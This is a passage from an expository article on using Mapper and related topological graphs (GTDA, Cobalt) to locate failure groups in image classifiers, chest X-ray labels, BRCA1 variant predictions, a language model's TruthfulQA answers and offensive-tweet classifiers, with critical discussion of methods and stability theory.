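The embeddings thus had no further influence after the lenses sorted the photographs into boxes. Two photographs with similar scores would share a node even if one showed a car and the other a cassette player. A useful cutoff would have to be smaller than about 1.4, the typical distance between unrelated embeddings, because unrelated directions in 128 dimensions are usually close to right angles.

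The 28% figure also reflects a difference in cleanup. GTDA merges small nodes and connects small components, which removes most of the fragments that count against Mapper here. Before merging, GTDA's network for the spiral also contained many tiny components and single nodes. Applying the same merging steps to the Mapper graph would show how much of GTDA's advantage comes from splitting one lens at a time.

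Other covers might have done better too. Saul and Arendt's sets, defined by the rank of each class, had already avoided the rapid growth in the number of boxes. *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024) addresses uneven data by making the cover's sets wider where lens values are sparse and narrower where they are dense. However, the paper's artificial test used a single lens with values from 0 to 10.

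Ball Mapper doesn't use a lens. It covers the data with balls of a fixed radius around selected points, makes each ball a node, and connects two nodes if their balls share a point. *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation* (2025) identifies it as one of only two such methods in topological data analysis that don't require the user to supply a lens. Applied to the Imagenette embeddings, it would group photographs by similarity alone, and the nodes could then be coloured by prediction.

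Using one box for every combination of ten or a thousand probabilities would still require too many boxes. But this experiment can't show that ordinary Mapper would have missed the cars, because it didn't include a version of Mapper that could separate them from other photographs with similar scores.

### Three classifiers on the whole of ImageNet

Liu and colleagues used GTDA to compare classifiers on the full ImageNet collection. AlexNet, from 2012, identifies about 60% of test images correctly. ResNet-50 reaches about 75%, and VOLO, one of the most accurate models when the preprint appeared, about 87%.

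They compared AlexNet with ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 with VOLO. For each pair, they built the neighbour graph from the embeddings of the more accurate model and used the two models' 2,000 probabilities as lenses. A group of similar photographs on which only one model does well can then appear as a separate part of the network.

| | AlexNet and ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and VOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,331,167 | 1,331,167 |
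| Nodes | 63,239 | 68,354 |
| Edges | 59,881 | 64,360 |
| Connected components | 3,395 | 4,046 |
| Nodes in the largest component | 169 | 79 |
| Photographs in the largest node | 330 | 643 |

GTDA took 7.24 hours for the first pair and about 5.2 hours for the second, on a server with 128 processor cores. Computing the predictions, embeddings and neighbour graph took about another 50 minutes for the first pair and almost four hours for the second. For Imagenette, the GTDA step took only seven seconds. The method can handle so many lenses because each split needs only the range of values in each lens, not a list of all possible boxes. On the four datasets that Liu and colleagues timed, GTDA was 2 to 15 times faster than t-SNE and 2 to 8 times faster than UMAP.

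The components are small enough to draw, but they have very few loops. In any graph, the number of independent loops equals the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus the number of components. For AlexNet and ResNet-50, that is

$$59{,}881 - 63{,}239 + 3{,}395 = 37$$

For ResNet-50 and VOLO, the result is 52. Almost every component is therefore a tree, with exactly one path between any two nodes. Repeated halving with an overlap of only 1% probably explains this. A path from a high-error region to a low-error one may depend on a few photographs that happened to fall in an overlap, or on an extra edge from the merging step.

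#### Screwdrivers, hooks and desktop computers

The graphs reveal a difference between AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the class "screwdriver". AlexNet recognised screwdrivers reliably only when both the handle and the tip were clearly visible. It often failed when a photograph showed just the tip or a small part of the handle, or a person using the tool. ResNet-50 was accurate on all these groups.

VOLO did better than ResNet-50 on the "hook" class. Both were accurate on photographs of a single hook. ResNet-50 did worse when only part of the hook was visible, when its shape was unusual or when there were many hooks, and it often predicted "chain" for photographs that contained both a hook and a chain.

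From such examples, Liu and colleagues suggest that complex backgrounds and partly visible objects matter to the improvement over AlexNet. The groups give this some support, and "screwdrivers with the handle out of view" is specific enough to test. Cropping the handle from photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly, or pasting the same screwdriver onto different backgrounds, would show whether either change causes the failures. The preprint does not report such an experiment, and "screwdriver" is one of a thousand classes.

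The accuracy figures for these groups also come mostly from training data. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so about 96% of the photographs in the graph are training images. All three models were trained on ImageNet, so a more powerful model may do well on an unusual group partly because it has memorised the labels. Computing accuracy on the validation images alone would avoid this, but few groups would have many of these.

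The choice of embeddings also affects which failures the graph groups together. In the comparison with AlexNet, two photographs count as neighbours if ResNet-50 represents them similarly. If AlexNet fails on a set of images that are similar in its own embeddings but not in ResNet-50's, these failures will be scattered over the graph. A second graph built from AlexNet's embeddings could bring them together.

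On "desktop computer", ResNet-50 and VOLO had nearly the same accuracy but misclassified different photographs. Many of the photographs on which they disagreed had several plausible labels. One group showed a desk, a monitor and a computer together. Another contained photographs labelled "mouse" that also showed a monitor or a keyboard. Some photographs of old-fashioned desktop computers had the label "screen" or "space bar". VOLO tended to classify all of these as "desktop computer".

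Liu and colleagues conclude that VOLO's predictions are more robust and less affected by other objects in the picture. But some of these predictions are errors according to the official labels, so the conclusion depends on the researchers' own reading of the photographs. Another possibility is that VOLO predicts "desktop computer" too often when it detects computer equipment.

Labels that list every object would help to settle this. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents ReImageNet, a new annotation of ImageNet's validation set with multiple labels per image, boxes around the objects and revised class definitions. With these labels, "desktop computer" would count as correct whenever the image contains one, and as wrong when it shows only a mouse and a keyboard. ReImageNet does not cover the training images, which make up most of each group in the Reeb networks.

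### Routers that are also networking products

Overlapping classes cause similar problems in data other than photographs. Liu and colleagues applied GTDA to a model that sorted 39,747 Amazon products into ten categories, using the text of customer reviews and data on which products people bought together. In the Reeb network, "Routers" were mixed with "Networking Products", and "Data Storage" with "Computer Components". The first mixture included modems and wireless access points, and the second included internal hard drives, which are both storage and components.

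Each product had only one label, and the way Liu and colleagues assigned it made the overlap worse. They went through a product's Amazon categories from the most general to the most specific and used the first that matched one of their ten classes. If Amazon listed a router under "Networking Products" and then under "Routers", its label became "Networking Products", while an identical router without the broader category became a "Router". A second, more advanced model confused the same categories, so they concluded that better algorithms were unlikely to improve the results much. Agreement between two models is limited support for that claim. Merging each pair of overlapping categories and recomputing the error rate would test it more directly, by showing how many of the mistakes disappear.

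## Chest X-rays and gene variants, where labels are missing or wrong

Colouring a graph by error rate requires the true label of every input. New data usually arrive without labels, and existing labels can be wrong, like those on the cars in Imagenette. *Topological structure of complex predictions* describes a way to estimate errors on a Reeb network using only the training labels. Liu and colleagues tried it on artificial data, gene variants and chest X-rays.

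### Estimating errors from nearby training labels

The estimate treats a prediction as doubtful when most of the training inputs around it have a different label. To find these surrounding inputs, GTDA uses the Reeb network to build a graph of individual inputs. It keeps an edge from the original neighbour graph only if both inputs belong to the same Reeb node, and adds the extra edges from the merging step.

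GTDA then spreads the training labels over these edges. Let $Q^{(0)}$ be a table with one row per input and one column per class. It has a 1 where a training input has that class as its label, and a 0 everywhere else. GTDA repeats the calculation

$$Q^{(i)} = (1-\alpha)\,Q^{(0)} + \alpha D^{-1} A\, Q^{(i-1)}$$

This is the formula that smoothed the predictions, with training labels in place of predictions and with only the remaining edges counted in $A$ and $D$. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and used 10 or 20 steps. GTDA finally divides each row by its sum, which gives a table $\hat{Q}$ whose rows add up to 1. If the model predicts class $\ell$ for input $i$, its estimated error is

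$$e_i = 1 - \hat{Q}_{i\ell}$$

Suppose four photographs of road signs form a chain A–B–C–D. A and D are training photographs, labelled "stop" and "no entry". B and C have no labels, and the model predicts "no entry" for both. After ten steps, the results are as follows.

| Photograph | Training label | Share for "stop" | Share for "no entry" | Prediction | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
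| A | stop | 0.96 | 0.04 | stop | 0.04 |
| B | none | 0.78 | 0.22 | no entry | 0.78 |
| C | none | 0.22 | 0.78 | no entry | 0.22 |
| D | no entry | 0.04 | 0.96 | no entry | 0.04 |

The prediction for B looks doubtful because B is next to a stop sign. If A and B had landed in separate Reeb nodes, no edge would connect them, so B would receive only the label "no entry" and its estimated error would fall from 0.78 to 0. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how GTDA divides the data.

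The model's uncertainty is a simpler measure that also needs no labels. It equals 1 minus the probability of the predicted class. If the model gave "no entry" a probability of 0.95 for photograph B, the uncertainty would be only 0.05.

### AUC, precision and recall

A common way to compare such scores is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose two wrong predictions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong prediction scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

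The AUC describes a whole ranking, but a person has to decide which cases to check. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really have the problem, and recall is the share of problem cases that the method flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged correctly}}{\text{all flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{flagged correctly}}{\text{all problem cases}}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the same four scores produce two flags, one of them correct. Precision and recall are both 0.5. A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

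On the artificial spiral of 1,000 points, with 10% used for training, the GTDA estimate had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for model uncertainty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can give similar estimates, or even correct the predictions. They argue that GTDA's advantage is that a user can see from the graph why a prediction is suspect. However, they did not measure whether the simplified graph gives better estimates than spreading the same labels on the original neighbour graph.

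### Doubtful labels in chest X-rays

The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients. A text-mining program labeled the images by searching their radiology reports for 14 diseases, so some labels are wrong because the program misread the report. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* nevertheless describes the collection as the de facto reference for comparing deep-learning models of chest disease.

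Liu and colleagues examined CheXNet, a 121-layer network that gives a probability for each of 14 diseases. They first reduced its output to normal or abnormal. If $v$ is the highest of the disease probabilities and $t$ is a threshold chosen on the training and validation data, the probability of "abnormal" is $\min(1, v/(2t))$, which equals 0.5 when $v = t$. GTDA then used 16 lenses, one each for normal and abnormal and one for each disease.

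Liu and colleagues were looking for wrong test labels, not CheXNet's mistakes. For each test image, they compared the estimated error with the apparent error, which is 1 if the prediction contradicts the test label and 0 if it agrees. They flagged the label when the two differed by more than 0.5.

With only two classes, this comparison doesn't depend on CheXNet's prediction. Let $q$ be the share of nearby training evidence that supports the test label. If CheXNet agrees with the label, the estimated error is $1-q$ and the apparent error is 0. If it disagrees, the estimated error is $q$ and the apparent error is 1. The two errors differ by $1-q$ in both cases, though Liu and colleagues also rescaled the estimates, so this may not hold exactly. In effect, they flagged a label when the training labels around the image contradicted it. CheXNet mattered mainly because its embeddings and probabilities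 determined which images counted as neighbours.

To check the flags, they used expert labels for 810 test images. The labels came from *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues, 2021), which took the majority opinion of three radiologists for each image. The labels were collected before GTDA produced its flags, so the flags could not have influenced the radiologists. The majority opinion differed from the original label for 222 images, or 27%.

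Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with one connected component of the Reeb network. It contained 53 images with expert labels, and 14 of the 17 labels that GTDA flagged there were wrong. The table compares this component with the others.

| | Images | Wrong labels | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated component | 53 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
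| All other components | 757 | 204 | 248 | 124 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Total | 810 | 222 | 265 | 138 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The illustrated component has more wrong labels than any other, which could be known only from the expert labels. The preprint does not explain the choice, but the component is not typical, so the totals are a much better guide. Among the other components with at least three wrong labels, precision ranges from 0 to 1, but most have ten expert labels or fewer, so the individual figures mean little. In the components with no wrong labels, GTDA flagged 33 of 208 images.

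The flags were still useful for deciding which images to check first. Of the 265 images GTDA flagged, 138 had wrong labels, compared with about 73 expected in a random selection of the same size. GTDA's AUC for finding wrong labels was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for self-confidence, a score based on the probability the model assigns to the existing label.

The flags were not accurate enough for automatic relabelling. Reversing all 265 flagged labels would correct 138 and make 127 wrong, reducing the number of wrong labels only from 222 to 211.

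Precision would also be lower in data with fewer wrong labels. GTDA found 62% of the wrong labels among the 810 images and raised a false alarm on about 22% of the correct ones. If only a tenth of the labels were wrong and these two rates stayed the same, precision would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.62}{0.1 \times 0.62 + 0.9 \times 0.22} \approx 0.24$$

The 810 images are not a random sample. Nabulsi and colleagues say the set over-represents certain conditions, such as collapsed lungs, and the radiologists judged 71% of the images abnormal.

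The expert labels are also uncertain. Two other radiologists, each working alone, disagreed with the majority opinion on roughly 12% to 16% of the images. Nabulsi and colleagues counted any clinically actionable finding as abnormal, while the original labels cover only 14 diseases. An image with some other finding could therefore count as mislabelled even if the text-mining program had read the report correctly.

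### Variants of the BRCA1 gene

The gene-variant case did test how well GTDA estimates a model's errors. Liu and colleagues took 23,376 records of BRCA1 variants from ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their clinical interpretations. Some mutations in BRCA1 greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. They used Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from long stretches of DNA, to compute how each variant changed 5,313 predicted measurements. They then trained a logistic regression on half of the records to classify variants as harmful or not.

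The GTDA estimate predicted the classifier's errors with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for model uncertainty. Because there were only two classes, Liu and colleagues could reverse doubtful predictions, and they did so whenever the estimated error exceeded the probability of the predicted class. A variant predicted harmful with a probability of 0.6 and an estimated error of 0.7 would become harmless, but with a probability of 0.8 it would stay harmful. Accuracy on the test half rose from 0.78 to 0.86, which removed over a third of the errors. Accuracy on the training half rose from 0.87 to 0.98, but this means little because the correction used the training labels.

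The test result may be too favourable as well. According to ClinVar's documentation, its summary file lists most variants twice, once for each of two versions of the human reference genome, so the 23,376 records may describe only about 11,700 variants. The component counts in the preprint fit this explanation, because the number of single-letter changes and the number of other mutations are both even numbers in component after component.

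If the data were split in half without keeping these pairs together, about half of the test records would have their paired record in the training half, with almost the same embedding and usually the same label. GTDA could then often get the right label from the paired record alone. Keeping both records in the same half would remove the problem, just as ChestX-ray14's own split keeps all images of a patient together. The AUC of 0.90 and the gain in accuracy are not reliable until the split has been checked for this.

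After the correction, Liu and colleagues noticed that variants within a stretch of about 17 amino acids still had different predictions. The ones predicted harmless changed a single letter of DNA, while the ones predicted harmful deleted, inserted or duplicated letters. This makes biological sense because deletions, insertions and duplications can also alter the amino acids that follow. A simple baseline that calls every single-letter change harmless and every other mutation harmful would agree with about 88% of the corrected predictions, according to the preprint's counts. Liu and colleagues do not report this baseline's accuracy against the actual labels.

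#### Where the estimates were wrong

For 2,031 variants, the estimated error differed from the actual error by more than 0.5. In the components that Liu and colleagues inspected, these mistakes involved variants with insignificant or conflicting evidence, or variants close to such cases in the training data. The 2,031 variants were spread over 771 Reeb nodes, 662 of which (86%, although the preprint gives 81%) contained at least one variant of this kind.

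That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tenth of all variants had insignificant or conflicting evidence and were scattered at random, a node of 20 variants would have a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, chance of containing at least one. The preprint does not report the percentage for nodes where the estimates were right, which is the comparison that matters.

The way the labels are defined makes the explanation plausible. According to ClinVar, the field that Liu and colleagues used is 1 if at least one current submission lists the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, even if that submission gives no criteria or evidence and better-documented ones list the variant as benign. A 0 means only that no current submission lists the variant as harmful, so variants with unknown effects also get a 0. A mistaken estimate may therefore be a reason to review a label, but it doesn't show which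 label is wrong.

### Mistakes that the estimate misses

A majority vote among nearby labels can correct a wrong label only if the nearby labels don't share its mistake. Suppose an input has five labelled neighbours, and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least three are wrong is then about 6%. If the five labels are instead all right or all wrong together, for example because a text-mining program always misreads the same phrase, that chance is 20%.

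The cars labelled "cassette player" are an example of a shared mistake. If the model labels a new photograph of a car "cassette player", and the closest training photographs are cars with the same wrong label, the estimated error will be close to zero, so a user who had only the estimates would have no reason to check the prediction.

Correct training labels can be just as misleading if the embedding puts an input in the wrong place. This could happen to the inoffensive tweets that the model in Rair and colleagues' study called offensive. If the embedding put them near tweets labeled offensive, those labels would match the wrong predictions, and GTDA would give the misplaced tweets low estimated errors. A whole group of them would be a serious failure mode that looked like one of the safest parts of the graph.

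The estimate also fails where training labels are scarce. If no training input lies within ten steps of a prediction, the prediction's row in the table contains only zeros and cannot be divided by its sum. A single distant label causes a less obvious problem. In a chain A–E–F where only A has a label, "stop", F receives about 0.08 for "stop" and nothing for any other class. Dividing by the sum turns this into a share of 1. The estimated error for F is then exactly 0 or 1, as extreme as if dozens of labelled stop signs surrounded it. Recording each row's sum before the division would show how little evidence supports such an estimate.

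## Questions a language model answers wrongly

A language model's benchmark score combines results on many kinds of question, so, like an image classifier's accuracy, it doesn't show which kinds the model gets wrong. In *Evaluating LLM Hallucinations with BluelightAI Cobalt* (2025), BluelightAI used a graph of similar questions to find the kinds that one model often gets wrong. The post is a vendor's account of its own tool, Cobalt. Gunnar Carlsson, one of Mapper's inventors, writes for BluelightAI's research pages.

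BluelightAI tested Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common myths and misconceptions. Much stronger models have appeared since. In the version of the benchmark BluelightAI used, every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Gemma answered 66.7% of the questions correctly.

### Five groups of questions

BluelightAI first looked at ten questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. Six were about the wording or origin of a famous quotation, such as what Darth Vader says to Luke. BluelightAI points out that this proves little, because nobody knows how many questions about quotations Gemma got right. The list of misread road signs had the same problem.

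Cobalt then returned five failure groups, with accuracy between 22% and 44%. Gemma did worse than random guessing on all five. This suggests that it was biased toward the wrong answers, although picking groups for their errors also lowers their accuracy.

The group with 22% accuracy consists mostly of questions about two people with the same first name. One question describes an inventor called Bill, known for jets and batteries, and offers the surnames Gates and Lear. The right answer is Lear, but Gemma usually chose the more famous person in questions like this. The other groups cover geography, laws and practices in different countries, a mixture of pseudoscience and misattributed quotations, and questions that confuse fact with opinion.

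Cobalt lists distinctive keywords to help a person name each group. According to BluelightAI's *Concept Overview*, it finds them with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that are common in a group but rare elsewhere. In a common version, the score of a word $w$ in a group $g$ is

$$n_{w,g} \, \ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $n_{w,g}$ is the number of times the word appears in the group, $N$ is the number of questions in the dataset, and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose "what" appears in 400 of 800 questions and "name" in 40, and each appears 20 times in a group. The score is about 14 for "what" and 60 for "name", so "name" is the better keyword.

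Keywords can show that a group of questions is about people's names, but not how the two answers to a question are related. Somebody had to read the questions to notice that the right answer was usually the less famous namesake.

### What is public about Cobalt

BluelightAI's *Mapping Concept Evolution* states that Cobalt is proprietary, but Cobalt's documentation describes the main steps. The user supplies an embedding and a distance. Cobalt then builds a graph whose nodes are groups of data points and whose edges connect groups that are similar in the embedding. The user can view this graph at several levels of coarseness.

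This description differs from Mapper's construction, in which an edge means that two nodes share an input. BluelightAI's *The Cobalt Workspace* lists settings for the maximum number of nodes and the maximum degree (normally the number of edges at a node), but it mentions no lens, cover or overlap. Cobalt may use a variant of Mapper internally, but the documentation is not detailed enough to rebuild the graph.

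The groups also depend on the embedding, as they did for the photographs. BluelightAI recommends using the model's own internal states when they are available, and a general-purpose embedding model otherwise. The post doesn't name the embedding used to produce the five groups, but it links to a notebook that readers can follow.

Cobalt picks connected regions of the graph with high error rates as failure groups. Its name for this method, "superlevel", is a mathematical term for the points where a function is at or above a threshold. On the graph of twelve inputs from earlier, an error-rate threshold of 60% would keep only the nodes ABC and GHI, as two separate groups with no correct answers. A threshold of 30% would also keep CDE and IJ, so the groups would be ABCDE, with an accuracy of 40%, and GHIJ, with an accuracy of 25%. The reported accuracy of a failure group therefore depends on the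 threshold, and the documentation does not describe how Cobalt chooses it.

Users can set a minimum and a maximum size for the groups, and Cobalt uses a clustering algorithm to split any group above the maximum. By default, a failure group must contain at least three failures. Cobalt's search for data points that are more common in one dataset than in another includes a test of statistical significance, but the settings for failure groups do not. It is therefore unclear what BluelightAI means by calling the five accuracies "significantly lower" than Gemma's average.

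### Accuracy for a group and for a type of question

Cobalt chose the groups for high error on the same questions used to calculate their error rates, which is enough to make Gemma look worse on those questions than it would on new ones. BluelightAI argues that the error rates are "good estimates" for each type of question, because Cobalt places similar questions together. This would be true if each group contained every question of one type and nothing else, and had not been chosen for its errors.

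A failure group may also miss some questions of the same type. Suppose a group contains 25 questions about namesakes and the model answers 6 of them (24%) correctly. If neighbouring nodes with low error rates contain another 15 such questions and the model answers 12 of those correctly, its accuracy on all 40 is 45%. BluelightAI suggests exploring each group's neighbourhood in the graph, which could uncover such questions, but the post doesn't report what the neighbourhoods contained.

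The group of pseudoscience and quotations has the opposite problem, because it combines two topics. An accuracy of 40% on its 30 questions could mean 60% on 15 questions about pseudoscience and 20% on 15 about quotations. The group's error rate therefore doesn't show how often Gemma gets misattributed quotations wrong, which was the post's original question. Even the group of namesakes is mixed, since it includes a question about whether Paul McCartney died in 1966.

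TruthfulQA labels every question with a category, and the categories include confusion between people and misquotations. The post does not report Gemma's accuracy by category. That simple check would have given an error rate for each type of question without selecting questions by error, and it would have shown whether the graph found anything that the existing labels miss.

### Features from inside the model

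A July 2025 follow-up, BluelightAI's *Using TDA and Sparse Autoencoders to Evaluate TruthfulQA*, looked for patterns within the same five groups. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to a single concept. One reason for this extra step is that the raw weights or activations of large language models yield only limited insights, according to *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

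The autoencoders covered four of Gemma's layers and had 131,072 features in total. BluelightAI recorded over 15 million activations on nearly 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That is around 375 active features per token, too many for a person to examine one by one. Cobalt therefore built a second graph, whose nodes contained similar features instead of similar questions. For each failure group, BluelightAI picked out the most distinctive groups of features and looked at the words that activated them most strongly.

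| First description of the group | What the features added |
|---|---|
| Namesakes | Repeated phrasing, such as "His name is", and a small set of famous people |
| Geography | Repeated sentence templates and many superlatives, such as "largest" |
| Laws and practices in different countries | Money and finance, with a strong focus on the United States |
| Pseudoscience and quotations | Many questions about dreams |
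| Fact and opinion | Repeated openings that ask for a "fact" some group of people knows |

BluelightAI acknowledges that many of these patterns reflect limits of the dataset. It counted 20 questions about namesakes, which involved only six famous people, with five questions each for Donald Trump and Elon Musk. If Gemma's preference for a famous person determines its answer to every question with that first name, the 20 questions provide only six independent observations. Training the model on them might make it careful with a few names and one style of question without making it better at telling other people apart.

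The follow-up also found that many questions in the last group offer "I have no comment" as an answer, which TruthfulQA includes so that a model can decline to give an opinion. BluelightAI concluded that this option doesn't work well when a model must choose between two answers. Some of the failures may therefore come from the format of the test.

The new descriptions further weaken the earlier claim about error rates, because the group that BluelightAI had named after laws and practices also includes financial questions. They do not explain why Gemma gets the questions wrong, since a feature can be distinctive of a group without being related to the errors. BluelightAI suggests that Gemma may struggle with comparisons, which are common in two of the groups. One could test this by checking whether Gemma is less accurate on all the questions that include a comparison than on all those that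 do not, or by writing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they include one.

With so many features, some findings may also be due to chance. *Geometry of Features in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that a few of many variables will seem to correlate with an outcome by accident, and it names standard corrections. Repeated phrases and names are safer findings because anyone can count them in the questions.

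### Tweets on which people disagree

Every question in TruthfulQA has a single right answer, but many language tasks depend on human judgement. Rair and colleagues' study of offensive tweets shows how this affects a search for failures. They built Mapper graphs from RoBERTa-Large's embeddings of test tweets, with a separate set for each level of agreement among the five people who judged each tweet. The table gives the model's accuracy and the share of connected components in which at least 90% of the tweets had the same label.

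| People who agreed | Model's accuracy | Components with uniform true labels | Components with uniform predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

The model could be very confident even when raters were split three to two. One tweet accused a state governor of trying to kill people. Three of the five raters found it offensive, but the model classified it as inoffensive with 96.4% confidence.

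A graph of these divided tweets coloured by error rate would show high error in many places, but some of that error would come from the labels. Suppose each person has an independent 60% chance of calling a tweet offensive. A panel of five would then have about a 32% chance of voting that it is inoffensive, so an answer marked wrong under one panel's label could be marked correct under another's. Colouring the graph by disagreement as well would help a reader distinguish these regions from ones where everybody agrees on the label and the model is wrong.

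HDBSCAN discarded 20% to 27% of the tweets as noise when the lenses followed the direction separating the two classes. Rair and colleagues found that the discarded tweets were more often ambiguous or close to the boundary between the classes, so many errors may be missing from those graphs.

The researchers repeated the analysis with five other language models and reported the same pattern of uniform predictions, but their figures are less consistent. For BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, only 54% to 69% of components had uniform predictions, depending on the level of agreement. Errors might be easier to separate from correct predictions in a graph of BERT-Base's embeddings than in a graph of RoBERTa-Large's.

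### Descriptions written by a language model

Reading every question in every group takes a long time, and keywords leave much of the interpretation to the reader. In *Explainable Mapper* (2026, first version July 2025), Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions instead. They studied how language models represent words rather than which questions the models get wrong, so each data point in their graphs is a word in a particular sentence.

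For each node, a language model receives the node's words and the sentences they appear in, and writes a short description with three keywords. It can also describe how two nodes differ or how the use of a word changes along a path. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and the graphs showed how BERT handles the word "since", which can refer to time or cause. The two meanings were mixed in the first layer, lay along a path in the sixth, and formed separate components in the last.

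A second procedure tests whether a description is stable:

1. A language model changes one word in each sentence, keeping the word under study.
2. The software discards the changed sentences whose embeddings have moved too far from the node.
3. The language model writes a new description from the remaining sentences.
4. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new descriptions, which serves as a consistency score.

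Yan and colleagues stress that a high score shows that a description is stable but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. A vague description can score well because it fits almost any set of sentences. "Words used in an economic context" would still fit a collection of economic texts after most small changes to the collection, and it would fit many other nodes just as well. Vagueness doesn't lower the score, because the procedure never tests the description on sentences from outside the node.

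Six researchers tried the system in 90-minute sessions. All were familiar with embeddings, but none had used Mapper. They found reading the descriptions much quicker than reading the sentences, though one called the descriptions "mostly accurate but a bit generic". In about half of the 26 cases that Yan and colleagues examined, the researcher had no hypothesis before seeing the model's description. One researcher could not interpret a node that contained "continue", "remain" and "account", then accepted the suggestion that it grouped verbs for ongoing states. People may be too ready to accept a plausible description when they have no hypothesis of their own, and the study did not measure how often the researchers' conclusions were right.

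*TopoAlign* (2026), which presents a way to compare the Mapper graphs of different models' representations, lists other uses of Mapper on language models and image classifiers. Researchers have used Mapper to track how representations change from layer to layer, during further training and under adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. Like Yan and colleagues, they mainly studied how a model organises its data.

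Automatic descriptions of failure groups would need a stricter test than consistency. A language model could describe the namesake group given its questions and similar ones that Gemma answered correctly. A second model, given only the description, could then pick out every matching question in TruthfulQA. If Gemma's accuracy on those questions was close to its overall 66.7%, the description would have missed what makes the group difficult.

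## Whether the graph survives a change of settings or data

Every failure group described so far came from a graph built with particular settings from one sample of inputs. Different settings can give different groups. In the twelve-input example, a larger cutoff merged the two groups of errors. Mathematicians have proved that Mapper graphs are stable under certain conditions, but these conditions rarely hold for images or sentences. Anyone who finds a failure group therefore has to test its stability by rebuilding the graph with other settings and other samples.

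### The nerve lemma

The nerve lemma concerns shapes covered by overlapping pieces. The nerve of the cover has a node for each piece, an edge for each pair of pieces that overlap, a filled triangle for every three pieces that share a point, and so on. The lemma says that the nerve has the same components and holes as the shape if every piece is contractible and every overlap is either empty or contractible. A region is contractible if it can shrink to a single point without leaving itself. A disc is contractible, but a ring or a region made of two separate parts is not.

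A circle shows why the condition matters. Suppose two arcs cover it, a top half and a bottom half that overlap slightly at both ends. Each arc is contractible, but their overlap has two separate parts. The nerve is two nodes joined by one edge, so it does not have the circle's hole. Three arcs that overlap only in pairs satisfy the condition. Their nerve is an empty triangle, which has one hole, like the circle.

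In a Mapper graph the clusters are the pieces, and the algorithm never checks their overlaps. There is no direct way to check them on real data either, because an overlap is a list of shared inputs, which does not show whether the region they came from is contractible or even connected.

A Mapper graph also omits the nerve's filled triangles, so three nodes that share an input form a loop in the graph even though the nerve has no hole there. This can happen whenever the graph is built with several lenses or an overlap above 50%, so loops in such graphs may not mean anything.

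### A small change in the lens

Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, compared the Mapper graph with the Reeb graph rather than with the whole shape. For a continuous shape with a single lens, they described each graph by its components, branches and holes. The span of a branch or hole is the range of lens values it covers.

In this ideal setting, Mapper can lose branches or holes but doesn't add any. A branch always survives if its span is longer than the longest interval in the cover. A hole disappears if its span fits inside the union of two neighbouring intervals.

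For example, suppose the lens is the probability a model gives the true class, and the cover is [0, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.6, 1]. The inputs form two arms that are separate for lens values between 0.28 and 0.72 and join at both ends. The middle slice contains only the separate parts of the arms, so it produces two nodes, and the graph has a loop. Now suppose retraining the model moves the lower junction by 0.03, from 0.28 to 0.31. The middle slice then includes the junction, so its two nodes become one, and the graph no longer separates the two kinds of input anywhere in that slice.

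Carrière and Oudot's stability theorem bounds the change in the list of branches and holes by the largest change in any lens value. The theorem allows the sudden merger in the example because their measure of change takes the cover into account. The original hole was only 0.02 away from fitting inside two neighbouring intervals, so its loss counts as a small change.

A more common measure, the bottleneck distance, doesn't take the cover into account. It pairs the features of two graphs as closely as possible and takes the largest mismatch, counting a feature with no partner as a mismatch of half its span. The missing hole counts as a mismatch of 0.22, seven times the change in the lens.

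Carrière and Oudot also found that even the smallest change in the lens can create new branches, while new holes appear only when the change exceeds a certain size. They concluded that small overlaps preserve more of the Reeb graph's features, while large overlaps help to prevent spurious holes. The user has to decide which matters more.

### Choosing settings from a sample

Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, extended the theory to a finite sample. Their version of Mapper joins all inputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other and treats the connected pieces of each slice as its clusters. With intervals of length $r$ that overlap by a fraction $g$, they proved that the bottleneck distance between the Mapper graph and the true Reeb graph is at most

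$$r + 2\,\omega(\delta)$$

where $\omega(\delta)$ is an upper limit on how much the lens can change over a distance $\delta$. The proof requires the inputs to lie on a smooth shape and three further conditions:

- The distance $\delta$ is at least four times the largest gap in the sample, meaning the farthest that any point of the shape lies from its nearest input.
- It is small compared with the bends in the shape, so that joining inputs does not create shortcuts.
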